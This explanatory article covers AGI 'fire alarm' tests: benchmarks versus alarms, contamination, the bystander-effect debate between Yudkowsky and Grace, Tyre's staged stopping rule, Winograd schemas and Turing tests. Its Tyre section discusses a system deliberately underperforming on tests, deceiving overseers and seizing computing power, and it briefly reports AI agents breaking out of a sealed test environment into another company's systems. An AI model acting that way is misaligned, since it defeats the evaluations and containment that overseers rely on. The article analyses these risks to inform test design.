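# Fire alarm tests for artificial general intelligence: choosing one, keeping it secret and acting on it

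## What a fire alarm test is and how it differs from a benchmark

A fire alarm test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or alarm test for short, is a hard test that people treat as a warning. They take a pass to mean that the AI system has reached general intelligence or is close to it. The phrase "fire alarm" goes back to a 2017 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and people also use it loosely. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an entry on the AI risk question-and-answer site AISafety.info, defines a fire alarm as any event signalling that AGI may be imminent. For an alarm test, someone chooses the event beforehand, decides how to measure it, and tells people what it would mean.

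The comparison is with a building's fire alarm. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge, meaning that each person knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts of events that changed how the public saw a technology, defines a fire alarm by common knowledge that it is time to act, so a striking result known only to one engineer would not qualify.

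No existing test has that standing. According to AISafety.info, many people once expected that a machine able to play chess or Go, pass for human in conversation, create art or drive a car would mean AGI was imminent, but they never agreed on any one of these milestones, and most people didn't take them as the signal when machines reached them. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

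### What counts as general intelligence

AGI is, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though almost every word of that definition is open to argument. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, examined nine well-known definitions and repeatedly found it unclear which tasks and which people they meant. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a well-educated adult as the standard and divided intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the theory behind human IQ tests. On their scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both scoring zero for storing new long-term memories. The researcher François Chollet focuses on how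 efficiently a system learns skills it has never practised. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that these definitions describe different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one.

Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones took the claim that they are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the claim couldn't be judged under the economic family without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, makes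 the same point for general readers, noting that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Financial interests make it harder to agree on a definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many of the definitions come from the companies that build the systems, which have an interest in when the label applies.

Passing a fixed test is evidence of general intelligence but never proof of it. Morris and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to show that a system is not AGI at a given level, by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it is AGI is much harder, because nobody can list every task a general intelligence could perform. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* gives a definition with the same asymmetry, in which AGI has arrived once people can no longer come up with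 problems that humans can solve and AI cannot. Morris and colleagues would like a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding new tasks. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

### How developers train and test a model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Each model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, the developer's software shows the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right word a little more likely next time. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a program that has learned grammar and, as Musser explains, a good deal about the world, because predicting words well requires both. Developers usually then train the model further on worked problems, or on its own attempts,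 which people or other programs grade.

Testing comes afterwards. The tester leaves the numbers alone, gives the model questions and scores the answers.

A test is meant to show how well someone would do on questions that are not on it. A teacher who sets twenty sums wants to find out whether a child can add, but if the child saw the sheet the night before, full marks may show only a good memory. Similarly, when a test question and its answer appear in a model's training text, training makes that answer more likely, and the model can produce it without working anything out. Researchers call it contamination when test items, their answers or close copies of them get into the training data. This can happen without any dishonesty, because developers gather billions of words of text from the internet, where people discuss well-known test questions and their answers.

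The usual remedy is a held-out set of items, which the tester keeps from developers and the public. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, for example, has a private set as well as its public puzzles.

A held-out set guards against leaked questions, but not against preparation for the type of question. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs ARC-AGI, warns that if a system has extensive knowledge of a particular task which a person would not have, its score reflects the developer's cleverness in supplying that knowledge. A developer who has never seen a secret item may still know what sort of puzzle to expect, and can write ten thousand similar ones for the model to practise on. The model may then become very good at that sort of puzzle without showing generalisation, the ability to do things outside what it trained on. A test of general intelligence is meant to detect that ability, and a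 system that passes without it has produced a false pass. Contamination and narrow practice can both lead to a false pass, but narrow practice leaves no leaked question to find.

### Alarm tests and benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which people repeatedly score systems to compare them and track progress. Most published AI test results are benchmark scores. An alarm test could contain the same kind of question, but people use it differently.

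| | Benchmark | Alarm test |
|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Comparing systems and tracking progress | Warning that AGI has arrived or is near |
| How often people run it | Constantly, often while a model is still in development | Seldom, for instance once on each major new system |
| Who sees the items | Often everyone, though some benchmarks have a held-out set | As few people as possible |
| What a small rise in score means | Some progress, worth reporting | Very little, unless it crosses the threshold |
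| What happens after a pass | Developers move on to a harder benchmark | People take the steps they agreed on beforehand |

Benchmarks are useful because they are finely graded. The rise from 27% to 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported gives some idea of how fast progress is and where the gaps are. But it doesn't show when to act, and people easily get used to a score that goes up a few points with each release. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *The AI Safety community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites large-scale experiments by Rachit Dubey in which people felt more urgency when they saw yes-or-no data (did the lake freeze this winter?) than when they saw a temperature curve. An alarm test also gives a yes-or-no result, but a passed test would need explaining in a way that a frozen lake doesn't, so the effect may well be weaker for AI.

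The last row of the table shows the clearest difference between the two. When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the latest version of ARC-AGI in one of two test set-ups, ARC Prize repeated that a full score would not be proof of AGI, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. The maker of a benchmark can reasonably say this, but if the maker of an alarm test had to say it after a pass, the alarm would have failed.

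It is hard to decide how often to run an alarm test. Another LessWrong post, *security mindset fire alarms and trigger signatures*, compares AI alarms to household smoke alarms, which have a test button and which some jurisdictions require to be independently checked. Pressing the button doesn't harm a smoke alarm, but running an AI alarm test can harm the test, because each run shows the items to a system and possibly to the company that operates it. If the test is run too seldom, a system might cross the line months before anyone checks. Somebody may also nominate a hard benchmark as an alarm, and an alarm test becomes a benchmark once its scores appear in every product announcement, even if its makers still call it an alarm.

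### Warning shots and forecasts

People often confuse an alarm test with a warning shot, which is a harmful incident that alerts people to a danger. AI Impacts quotes a strict definition of a warning shot under which only a global catastrophe counts. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* also records a broad sense that includes any worrying event an AI system causes, even an attempted escape that someone stops before it does damage. For example, AISafety.info calls the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant a notable warning shot, although AI Impacts lists the harm as too small to measure. OpenAI used the term in something like the broad sense in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*.

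A warning shot differs from an alarm test in being about what a system did rather than what it can do. A fairly narrow program, far from general intelligence, can cause a frightening accident, and a very capable one that behaves well will cause none. Nor can anyone choose what a warning shot will be about. AI Impacts describes how opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, two events whose relevance to modified crops it rates as low. The designer of an alarm test can choose an event that bears on the danger and hurts no one. But a passed test alerts only those who already accept what it stands for, whereas an accident alarms the public without further argument.

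A forecast gives a probability for something that has not happened yet, whereas the result of an alarm test is a fact about a system that exists now. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys whose median estimate for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. Such estimates can change for years without indicating a particular day to act. If an alarm is meant to go off before AGI arrives, someone still has to forecast the lead time, which is the time between the alarm and AGI's arrival.

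### Why recognition is a problem

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that wants better exam results can drill its pupils in past papers, raising their marks without improving their understanding.

An alarm test is very vulnerable to this because a pass alerts people only if they have heard of the test and take it seriously. That attention also makes a pass valuable, which gives developers a reason to work towards it. Aguilera Briones notes that the timing of an AGI declaration affects company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation, so the reward could be large. *how to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in the hope that a round of failures would deflate hype, and adds that it would be wonderful if the test also gave teams a clear target. A clear target makes sense for a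 prize, but it is a problem for an alarm because every team that trains for the test makes a pass weaker evidence of general ability.

One reply is that a broad enough test avoids the problem, since working towards a test of everything people can do would mean building AGI. The living benchmark that Morris and colleagues have in mind leans towards this breadth, but it would probably be large, slow to run and always under revision, so the public seems unlikely to treat it as an alarm. Another reply is to tell people that the test exists, who runs it and what a pass would mean, while keeping the questions and even the kind of task secret. However, people might not believe a result they could not inspect.

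Someone who wants to build an alarm test therefore has to decide what the alarm is for, then which task to use, where to put the threshold and how much a pass would show. They then have to judge how far developers are likely to work towards the test, and decide which details to keep from them and how to make a secret result believable. Finally, before anyone runs the test, people need to settle what they will do when the alarm sounds.

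## Deciding what the alarm is for

The right design for an alarm test depends on who is supposed to respond to it and why they haven't already. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argues that people who can see a danger often do nothing because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by removing that fear. He thinks no result in AI will do the same for AGI, so waiting for one is a mistake. Some parts of this argument have held up better than others.

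### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence is a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire, then piped what looked like smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

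The result for the groups of three is more striking than it looks, because any of the three members could have reported the smoke. If each had behaved like the lone students, 25% of whom didn't report it, all three would have failed to report it in about 1.6% of groups (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and someone would have reported it in about 98%. Someone actually did in 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

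*Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, gives the standard explanation. One part is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person is privately unsure, tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people trying to look calm. The other is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes somebody else will act first.

The participants didn't mention embarrassment. Those who had stayed told Latane and Darley that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two people, from different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room.

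Another experiment by the same psychologists is harder to explain by embarrassment. Darley and Latane let students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. Some students believed nobody else could hear it, while others believed four more people could. The supposed listeners could not see one another, so nobody risked looking foolish in front of the others. The students who thought they were alone were much more likely to help, and on average they reacted more than three times as fast. The psychologists reasoned that a bystander who can't observe the others can tell himself that somebody must already be doing something.

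An alarm that everyone hears should help if people stay put because they find each other's calm reassuring. But it may do little if they expect someone else to deal with the problem, since each of them will know that plenty of other people have heard it.

Later research mostly supports the basic finding. *The bystander-effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed work from the 1960s to 2010 and described many studies in which the presence of others made people less likely to help. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, adds that personality and background made little difference in the early work, which suggests that changing the situation will do more than looking for braver people. However, *Bystander Effect* (2019), an article for general readers, reports a study of security-camera footage from cities in several countries, in which large crowds seemed much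 more helpful than the laboratory work had implied. All of this research is about emergencies that last minutes. People have been arguing with each other about AI for years, so the experiments are only a loose guide to how they will behave.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm for AGI

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. He can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. If people hesitated because they thought a fire was unlikely, they would hesitate more over an alarm than over smoke, but he believes they hesitate less. He concludes that what feels like uncertainty about the danger is really worry about what other people believe.

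He suggests a way for readers to check this in themselves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years, and feels that this is too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone else on Earth has the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, the estimate can't have been what was holding them back, because it hasn't changed.

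Yudkowsky accepts that for AGI there will be smoke, meaning results that ought to worry people, but he claims that people will always be able to argue about what the results mean. One reason is that nobody knows in advance how much thinking a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be ones that people thought were harder than they are. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, researchers learned a little about progress in AI and more about chess, which turned out not to need general methods. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because its methods were less specialised. But he did not claim to know that it meant AGI within ten years. He wrote that knowing this would require statistics from a thousand Earths that had all reached the same point.

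Yudkowsky thinks experts are not much help either, because an invention can seem as remote two years before it arrives as it did fifty years before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one three years later. Both men were leading the work, and people further from it knew less. Two bad forecasts don't show how often experts are wrong, but Yudkowsky claims only that experts who say an invention is far off sound equally confident whether or not they are right.

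He also looked at what leading researchers said would convince them. They expected to see how to build AGI with the tools they had, but by the time anyone knows how to build it, little warning is left. They expected their own work to become less of a struggle, but it will always feel like one because top researchers are paid to work on hard problems. They also expected the systems to impress them in ordinary conversation, but he thought a system able to impress them across the board would more or less be AGI already.

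A survey of 352 researchers gave him further evidence that experts have no settled view. They gave even odds that within 44 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the automation of all occupations, which sounds like much the same thing, the figure was 121 years. The gap may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the people asked about occupations had already given dates for several particular jobs and may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later than any of them.

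Yudkowsky predicts that no sign short of a working AGI will get everyone to agree that AGI is ten, five or two years away. He adds that nobody has described a convincing alarm, and that a description would have to include how much time is left when the alarm sounds and which projects are worth starting only then. It is fair to require both of any alarm test.

Yudkowsky also argues against waiting with a comparison he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Anyone who had a real plan to wait could say what they would do and when, and Yudkowsky takes the lack of any such timetable as a sign that people are putting the work off. He doubts that a society that has mishandled the early evidence will do better when it gets a slightly clearer sign.

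### What real fire alarms do

Katja Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disagrees with its account of fire alarms. She takes no position on whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but she doubts that even fires have alarms of the kind he describes.

People often ignore real alarms. Grace found a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. The woman who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and many became increasingly nervous. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert later said that customers who could smell smoke and hear the alarms had thought they had time to finish their meals. Grace also collected social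 media posts, one of which described men who carried on with a meeting through an alarm even though representatives of the town's fire marshals were in the room.

This evidence is mostly anecdotal. The researchers never wrote up the filmed rerun, and a search for people ignoring alarms will find some. The evidence shows that an alarm doesn't reliably get a group moving, but not how often one fails.

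Grace also asks what a fire alarm is supposed to make common knowledge. The best candidate is that it is now acceptable to leave. It can't be that there is a fire, since there usually isn't one, or that there is, say, a 1% chance of a fire, since hardly anyone knows the chance. But if Alice knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, she can't be sure that Bob thinks leaving is acceptable, and Bob can't be sure about Alice. Once people know that alarms sometimes fail to make this common knowledge, it is hard for any alarm to do so completely.

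She guesses that alarms help in several more ordinary ways. They wake people, reach those too far away to smell the smoke, and make an unbearable noise. In schools and student residences, an alarm also means that someone in authority expects everyone to leave, and staying would cause more fuss than going. In the second film, people who had been waiting around moved quickly once a fire warden in a vest told them to.

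An alarm also gives people evidence they can cite to others. If Grace gets up because she smells smoke, her friends may think she is fussing, but if an alarm has gone off, they don't have to rely on her judgement. Signals can help in this way to varying degrees, and people don't all need to hear the same one at the same time. Grace suggests that asking "have you seen GPT-3 though?", referring to the language model OpenAI released in 2020, works better in an argument than saying that AI seems scary.

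### How concern spreads in a group

Grace thinks that when people act without waiting for an alarm, conversation usually prompts them. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another says it might be smoke, and someone gets up to look. Each reply makes it easier or harder to take the matter further, until the group is either worried or reassured. People who fear embarrassment may make their first remark as a joke, which slows things down, but she doesn't think it stops them.

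Leaving is hardest for the first person. After that, the others have more reason to think there is a fire, and they will have company outside. Eventually the people outside may become a group with its own loyalties, which newcomers can join without standing out. This can go wrong if concern about a danger comes to mark someone's political side, as she thinks happened with climate change.

Her historical examples include the ozone layer, which small groups were already investigating before a 1976 report by the United States National Academy of Sciences strongly supported the theory that certain chemicals were destroying it. Several countries then banned those chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, began with a few scientists uneasy about particular experiments and grew until researchers held a conference on it at Asilomar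 in California. Some scientists objected throughout. She also mentions machine learning researchers, who had become concerned without any alarm. In a survey she helped to run, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

These examples are quick sketches (Grace took the ozone one from Wikipedia), and they don't show that concern grows quickly enough. She admits that the process doesn't seem obviously adequate. In a footnote, she says she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that coordinated action on it will come too late.

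She isn't convinced that fear of seeming afraid is the main obstacle, either. Groups have more information than individuals, so in some cases the calm group may be right and the person alone may be overreacting. She would also find it awkward to do things that wouldn't make her look frightened, such as wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation in front of a class, or walking out of a room because banknotes seemed to be falling past the window. Leaving a group may be awkward because it looks like asking the others to follow, which is embarrassing if they don't. If so, someone in the smoky room could make it easier to leave by announcing that they are unreasonably cautious. If the problem were shame about fear, that announcement would make it worse.

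Grace lists sixteen remedies, and several of them bear on alarm tests. People can decide on a precaution long before the emergency, when being careful doesn't make anyone look scared, and they can give somebody the authority to enforce it. They can also write down in advance what would make them act, so that they notice if they later start making excuses. Someone with a worry can discuss it with one person before raising it in front of a room. A large audience can be split into small groups, some of which will probably decide to leave and encourage the rest to follow. Another remedy is to make a fire alarm. Grace points out that people built the fire alarms we have and taught each other what they mean.

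### Which of Yudkowsky's steps survive

Good evidence shows that people respond more slowly when others are present, at least in short emergencies. The evidence that they are mainly afraid of looking foolish is weaker, because the seizure experiment produced the same effect without an audience. Grace's objections also seriously weaken the idea that a fire alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge. It may sometimes do that, but authority, habit and simple information seem to matter at least as much.

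Yudkowsky's prediction that no AI result will settle the matter has held up better. The disagreement over whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI is the kind of argument he expected. But his prediction is most convincing for results that nobody had agreed on beforehand. It applies less clearly to a test whose meaning people have agreed on in advance, as they did with fire alarms. Yudkowsky could reply that people will never agree on what a test means, and the disagreement over what AGI means gives him some support. A company's board or a group of specialists might still agree on a test, even though a whole society probably won't.

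His advice not to wait rests on the comparison with the alien spaceship, so it holds up whatever one thinks about fire alarms. Grace cautions that the absence of an alarm is no reason for someone who was unconvinced to rush into action. She says they should look at the evidence again and allow for the possibility that the people around them have made them too relaxed.

The argument against waiting works well for research, which takes a long time and costs little compared with the danger. It works less well for precautions that are too expensive to take on weak evidence, such as halting the training of a new model. People may reasonably want a clear trigger for those. Such precautions would also answer Yudkowsky's question about which projects are worth starting only when the alarm sounds.

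### Evidence, a public signal or a stopping rule

Different people would have to take those precautions, and a test that works for one group may be useless for another. A test could serve as evidence for experts, as a public signal that makes action acceptable, or as a stopping rule inside one laboratory.

Experts will look for other explanations of a pass, so they will want to know exactly what the system did, how much help it had and whether it had practised on something similar. A test meant for experts doesn't need to be known to the public, and experts may learn more from a detailed score than from a pass or fail. They need to commit themselves beforehand, because once a machine has done something, it is easy to decide that the task wasn't so hard. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of experts what AI could not do within two years, and few of them answered. A designer could survey researchers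 about what result would convince them that AGI was close and how much warning it would give. Their answers would probably differ widely, but the designer could look for a task that appears on several lists.

A public signal has to show many people at once that a particular precaution is now reasonable. Grace suggests a measure of risk that triggers a broadcast alert and a call for specific people to do a specific thing. People would have to see the measure as authoritative, or at least worth taking seriously, before it was used. Practice might help too, since most people have taken part in fire drills since childhood.

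Grace adds that the measure "needn't be accurate at all". That standard seems too loose for AGI. A false fire alarm sends everyone outdoors for ten minutes, whereas halting AI development over a false alarm could cost companies and governments a great deal, and they would be slower to respond the next time. Grace once had to leave an Oxford residence so often in a short period that by the last alarm she had more or less stopped worrying about fire.

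Grace recommends publicising how far away the threshold is. That would help people prepare, but it would also give developers a score to improve. An alarm could also encourage some developers to race for AGI.

With a stopping rule, the test only has to convince the people who can stop the work. A company that develops AI models can adopt such a rule without persuading the public or its competitors. Someone in the company monitors the safety of its projects and has the authority to stop one, a role Grace compares to a fire warden's. If the rule is already in writing, the warden doesn't have to decide on the day how frightened to be. The warden needs a test that is quick enough to run many times during a model's training and sensitive enough to detect small changes.

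### Stopping at "chimpanzee level"

Eli Tyre, who has also written online about the risks of AI, proposed a stopping rule of this kind. A laboratory would train a system in small steps, check its capabilities regularly, and stop when the system reached "chimpanzee level". Tyre added "whatever that means", acknowledging that the level still needed a definition. He wanted to keep developers from overshooting and building a system much more capable than they realised.

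In his version, the laboratory at first keeps the system's design fixed and gradually gives it more or better training data. When that stops producing much improvement, the laboratory changes the design slightly or gives the system more computing power, then trains and tests it again. It runs the tests on copies, so the system that continues training has no memory of them. If the scores start to climb steeply, the laboratory takes smaller steps and tests more often.

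Suppose the scores are reliable, the laboratory sets its limit at 40 on some scale, and the system never gains more than 3 points between tests. If the laboratory stops at the first score of 40 or more, the system can't end up above 43. Halving the size of these steps roughly halves the possible overshoot but requires about twice as many tests. The distance between chimpanzees and humans on the scale doesn't matter, as long as it is more than one step.

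This protection disappears if the system makes a large jump between two tests. Taking smaller steps when progress speeds up would help only if the scores began to rise faster before the jump. Someone also has to choose the limit, and a laboratory that set it too high would stop too late.

A bigger problem is that a machine's abilities may not resemble those of any animal. Tyre expected early general systems to be sophisticated in ways that people don't naturally think of and weak in many of the ways that the tests measure. He found this slightly surprising, since developers would presumably be training for the measures they used. But Goodhart's law suggests that such training would make the measures a less reliable guide to a system's abilities.

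GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues drew up, which shows how uneven a system's abilities can be. A chimpanzee can remember where it found food last week but can't write an essay, so it is hard to say whether a system with GPT-5's abilities is above or below chimpanzee level, and a single number would hide this unevenness. Tyre wondered whether a test could measure the danger directly, for instance by looking at how well a system plans actions to bring about a result. This seems a better basis for a stopping rule than comparison with an animal, although developers would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

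The proposal also depends on the system doing its best. A system that understood it was being tested might deliberately score low. Tyre thought this unlikely at chimpanzee level, because an animal would hardly work out that people were overseeing it in a simulation and that it should deceive them. He expected a machine's first attempts at deception to be as transparent as a small child's. He also thought a system would have to be very intelligent to see the advantage of seizing more computing power, though it might see this sooner if it remembered earlier rounds in which extra resources had made it more capable. This was another reason to keep such memories from it.

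These are guesses, as he said himself, and they apply only to a laboratory that stops early. Today's leading models are far beyond any animal in language and programming. Their developers can no longer stop at chimpanzee level or rely on the system being too simple to deceive its testers. Taking small steps and checking often could still work with a higher limit, but the tests would have to allow for a system that deliberately hides some of its abilities.

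Tyre thought that the same tests might serve as "a kind of fire alarm" for everyone. If any laboratory's system reached the agreed level on a known set of tests, developers could respond by pooling their resources and working on safety. He wrote that a pass would be just another milestone unless people had already reached a strong consensus that the tests were an alarm. The tests would also have to resist being "clever Hans'ed", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around it.

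Using one set of tests for both jobs would be difficult, because a laboratory that checks its system at every step will get to know the tests well, which would spoil them as an alarm. The laboratory could instead use its own tests from day to day, while an outside body keeps a separate alarm test and runs it only when the laboratory's scores approach the limit.

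## Choosing a task that signals general intelligence

A good alarm task is hard to pass without general ability, and systems start to pass it early enough for the warning to be useful. Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. A system that could hold any office job for a year would convince almost everyone, but it would already be AGI, so the alarm would give no notice. A task that needs only some of the abilities in general intelligence can give more notice, but developers may build a system that does that task and little else. If a task is hard for reasons unrelated to intelligence, AGI may arrive before any system passes it.

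Anyone choosing a task therefore has to predict when machines will be able to do it and what their success will mean. Experts have made both kinds of prediction publicly, and have been less accurate about what success would mean.

### Two answers from a panel

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, sounding much less sure than they had about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Systems had recently scored between 50% and 60% on these, and guessing gets 50%. The panellist who chose these felt quite confident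 that nobody would reach 80% or 90% within two years, whatever technique they used.

Yudkowsky adds that a breakthrough came a few months later. He also cites a paper with a score of up to 70% that could have appeared within 44 days of the conference. But the panellist's forecast seems to have held. Yudkowsky wrote that it had a year left, which puts the deadline around the end of 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists no score above 80% before June 2019, a few months after that deadline.

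The dishwasher answer is harder to check because it leaves open whether one robot in one kitchen would count. It would also make a poor alarm, since a program could match people at most intellectual work while robot hands were still too clumsy to handle wine glasses.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the panel kept quiet because the question forced them to predict actual research results, which they knew was difficult. He also mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was there, and that anyone who named too easy a task could expect DeepMind to do it. Naming a task in front of people who could get an AI to do it may be enough to make it a target.

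### Winograd schemas

Most people are bad at chess and Go but no less intelligent for it, so machines that won at those games showed little sign of general intelligence. Understanding pronouns looked like a more promising test because almost everyone does it without effort. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. The tester picks one sentence at random and asks what is too large, or too small.

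To answer, people seem to use their knowledge that big things don't fit into small containers. Other schemas drew on what people know about gratitude, stacking sacks or seeing past a pillar. Levesque thought the test would be easy to mark and hard to cheat on. A program that always chose the nearest noun would get only one sentence of each pair right, so it would average 50%. He also excluded sentences whose answers could be guessed from simple word associations, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. The words "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People score around 95%. The designers believed that a system with enough knowledge to match people's scores would also know a great deal more.

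The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The organisers gave six systems a qualifying set of 60 pronoun problems, and the best one scored 58%. Most of the other entrants had supplied only the facts needed for the published examples, and their systems did no better than chance on new ones. By 2019, systems had beaten the test. In the table, the 2018 score comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) and the others from Kocijan and colleagues.

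| Date | Score | What the system had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 pronoun problems in the contest |
| 2018 | 57.1% | The 285 published sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 of the published sentences |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | Schemas from a collection the designers had not released |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | 273 of the published sentences |

The systems that did this were language models that developers had trained further on problems like those in the test. The researchers behind the 90.1% score had paid online workers to write about 44,000 such problems. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. In 2011 another researcher, Ed Hovy, had predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources would probably solve the challenge.

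Leaked answers can't fully explain the result, because the 89.0% score was on unreleased schemas. Carelessly written sentences can't fully explain it either. Researchers found that word associations revealed the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences, but a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. The models had learned something about pronouns that carried over to new sentences.

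But Kocijan and colleagues, who include Levesque's two main collaborators on the test, thought the models had not learned common sense. They cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who found that models did significantly worse when the marking was stricter and when the training and test items offered fewer shortcuts. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't identify the right explanation for that choice. All this concerns the models of that time, and later ones are far more capable.

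Several people had predicted the problem. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to one of the designers in 2011 that a prize would attract clever engineers, who would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without advancing the understanding of language. Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing the test would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. Anyone proposing an alarm task should have to answer the same question before anyone runs the test.

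The designers say their main mistake was assuming that a machine would need common sense to understand pronouns because people use it to do so. They also admit that the schemas covered too little of what people know, with hardly any about ethics, crafts or what people know about each other's beliefs. Good schemas were so hard to write that Ernest Davis, one of the designers, managed only about three an hour.

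In hindsight, the schemas had some value as an early warning. The systems that beat them were large language models, the same general approach that later produced GPT-4 and its successors. Someone who became more worried about AI in 2019 because of that result would have had a point. However, the score alone didn't justify the worry, since a program built only for pronouns could have got the same score. They would have needed to know how the system did it and to guess, correctly, that the method would work for much else. The final rise was also fast, from 72.5% to 89.0% in about a month, although on different sets of sentences. Anyone who plans to watch a score and prepare when it gets close may not have enough time.

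### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. If interrogators can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing argued that people would then have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. He expected the test to require broad ability, because an interrogator could ask about almost anything.

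Some critics thought the Turing test too easy because people are poor judges. Others thought it too hard because the machine has to deceive, while the human only has to be honest. Chollet (2019) complained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the test leaves defining intelligence to judges who have no clear definition themselves. He believed Turing had meant it as a device for a philosophical argument.

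Language models did fairly well in a simpler version, in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% in a later experiment. Real people still did better than GPT-4 in both experiments, with judges recognising them as human about two-thirds of the time.

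In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran Turing's version with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the interrogator. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

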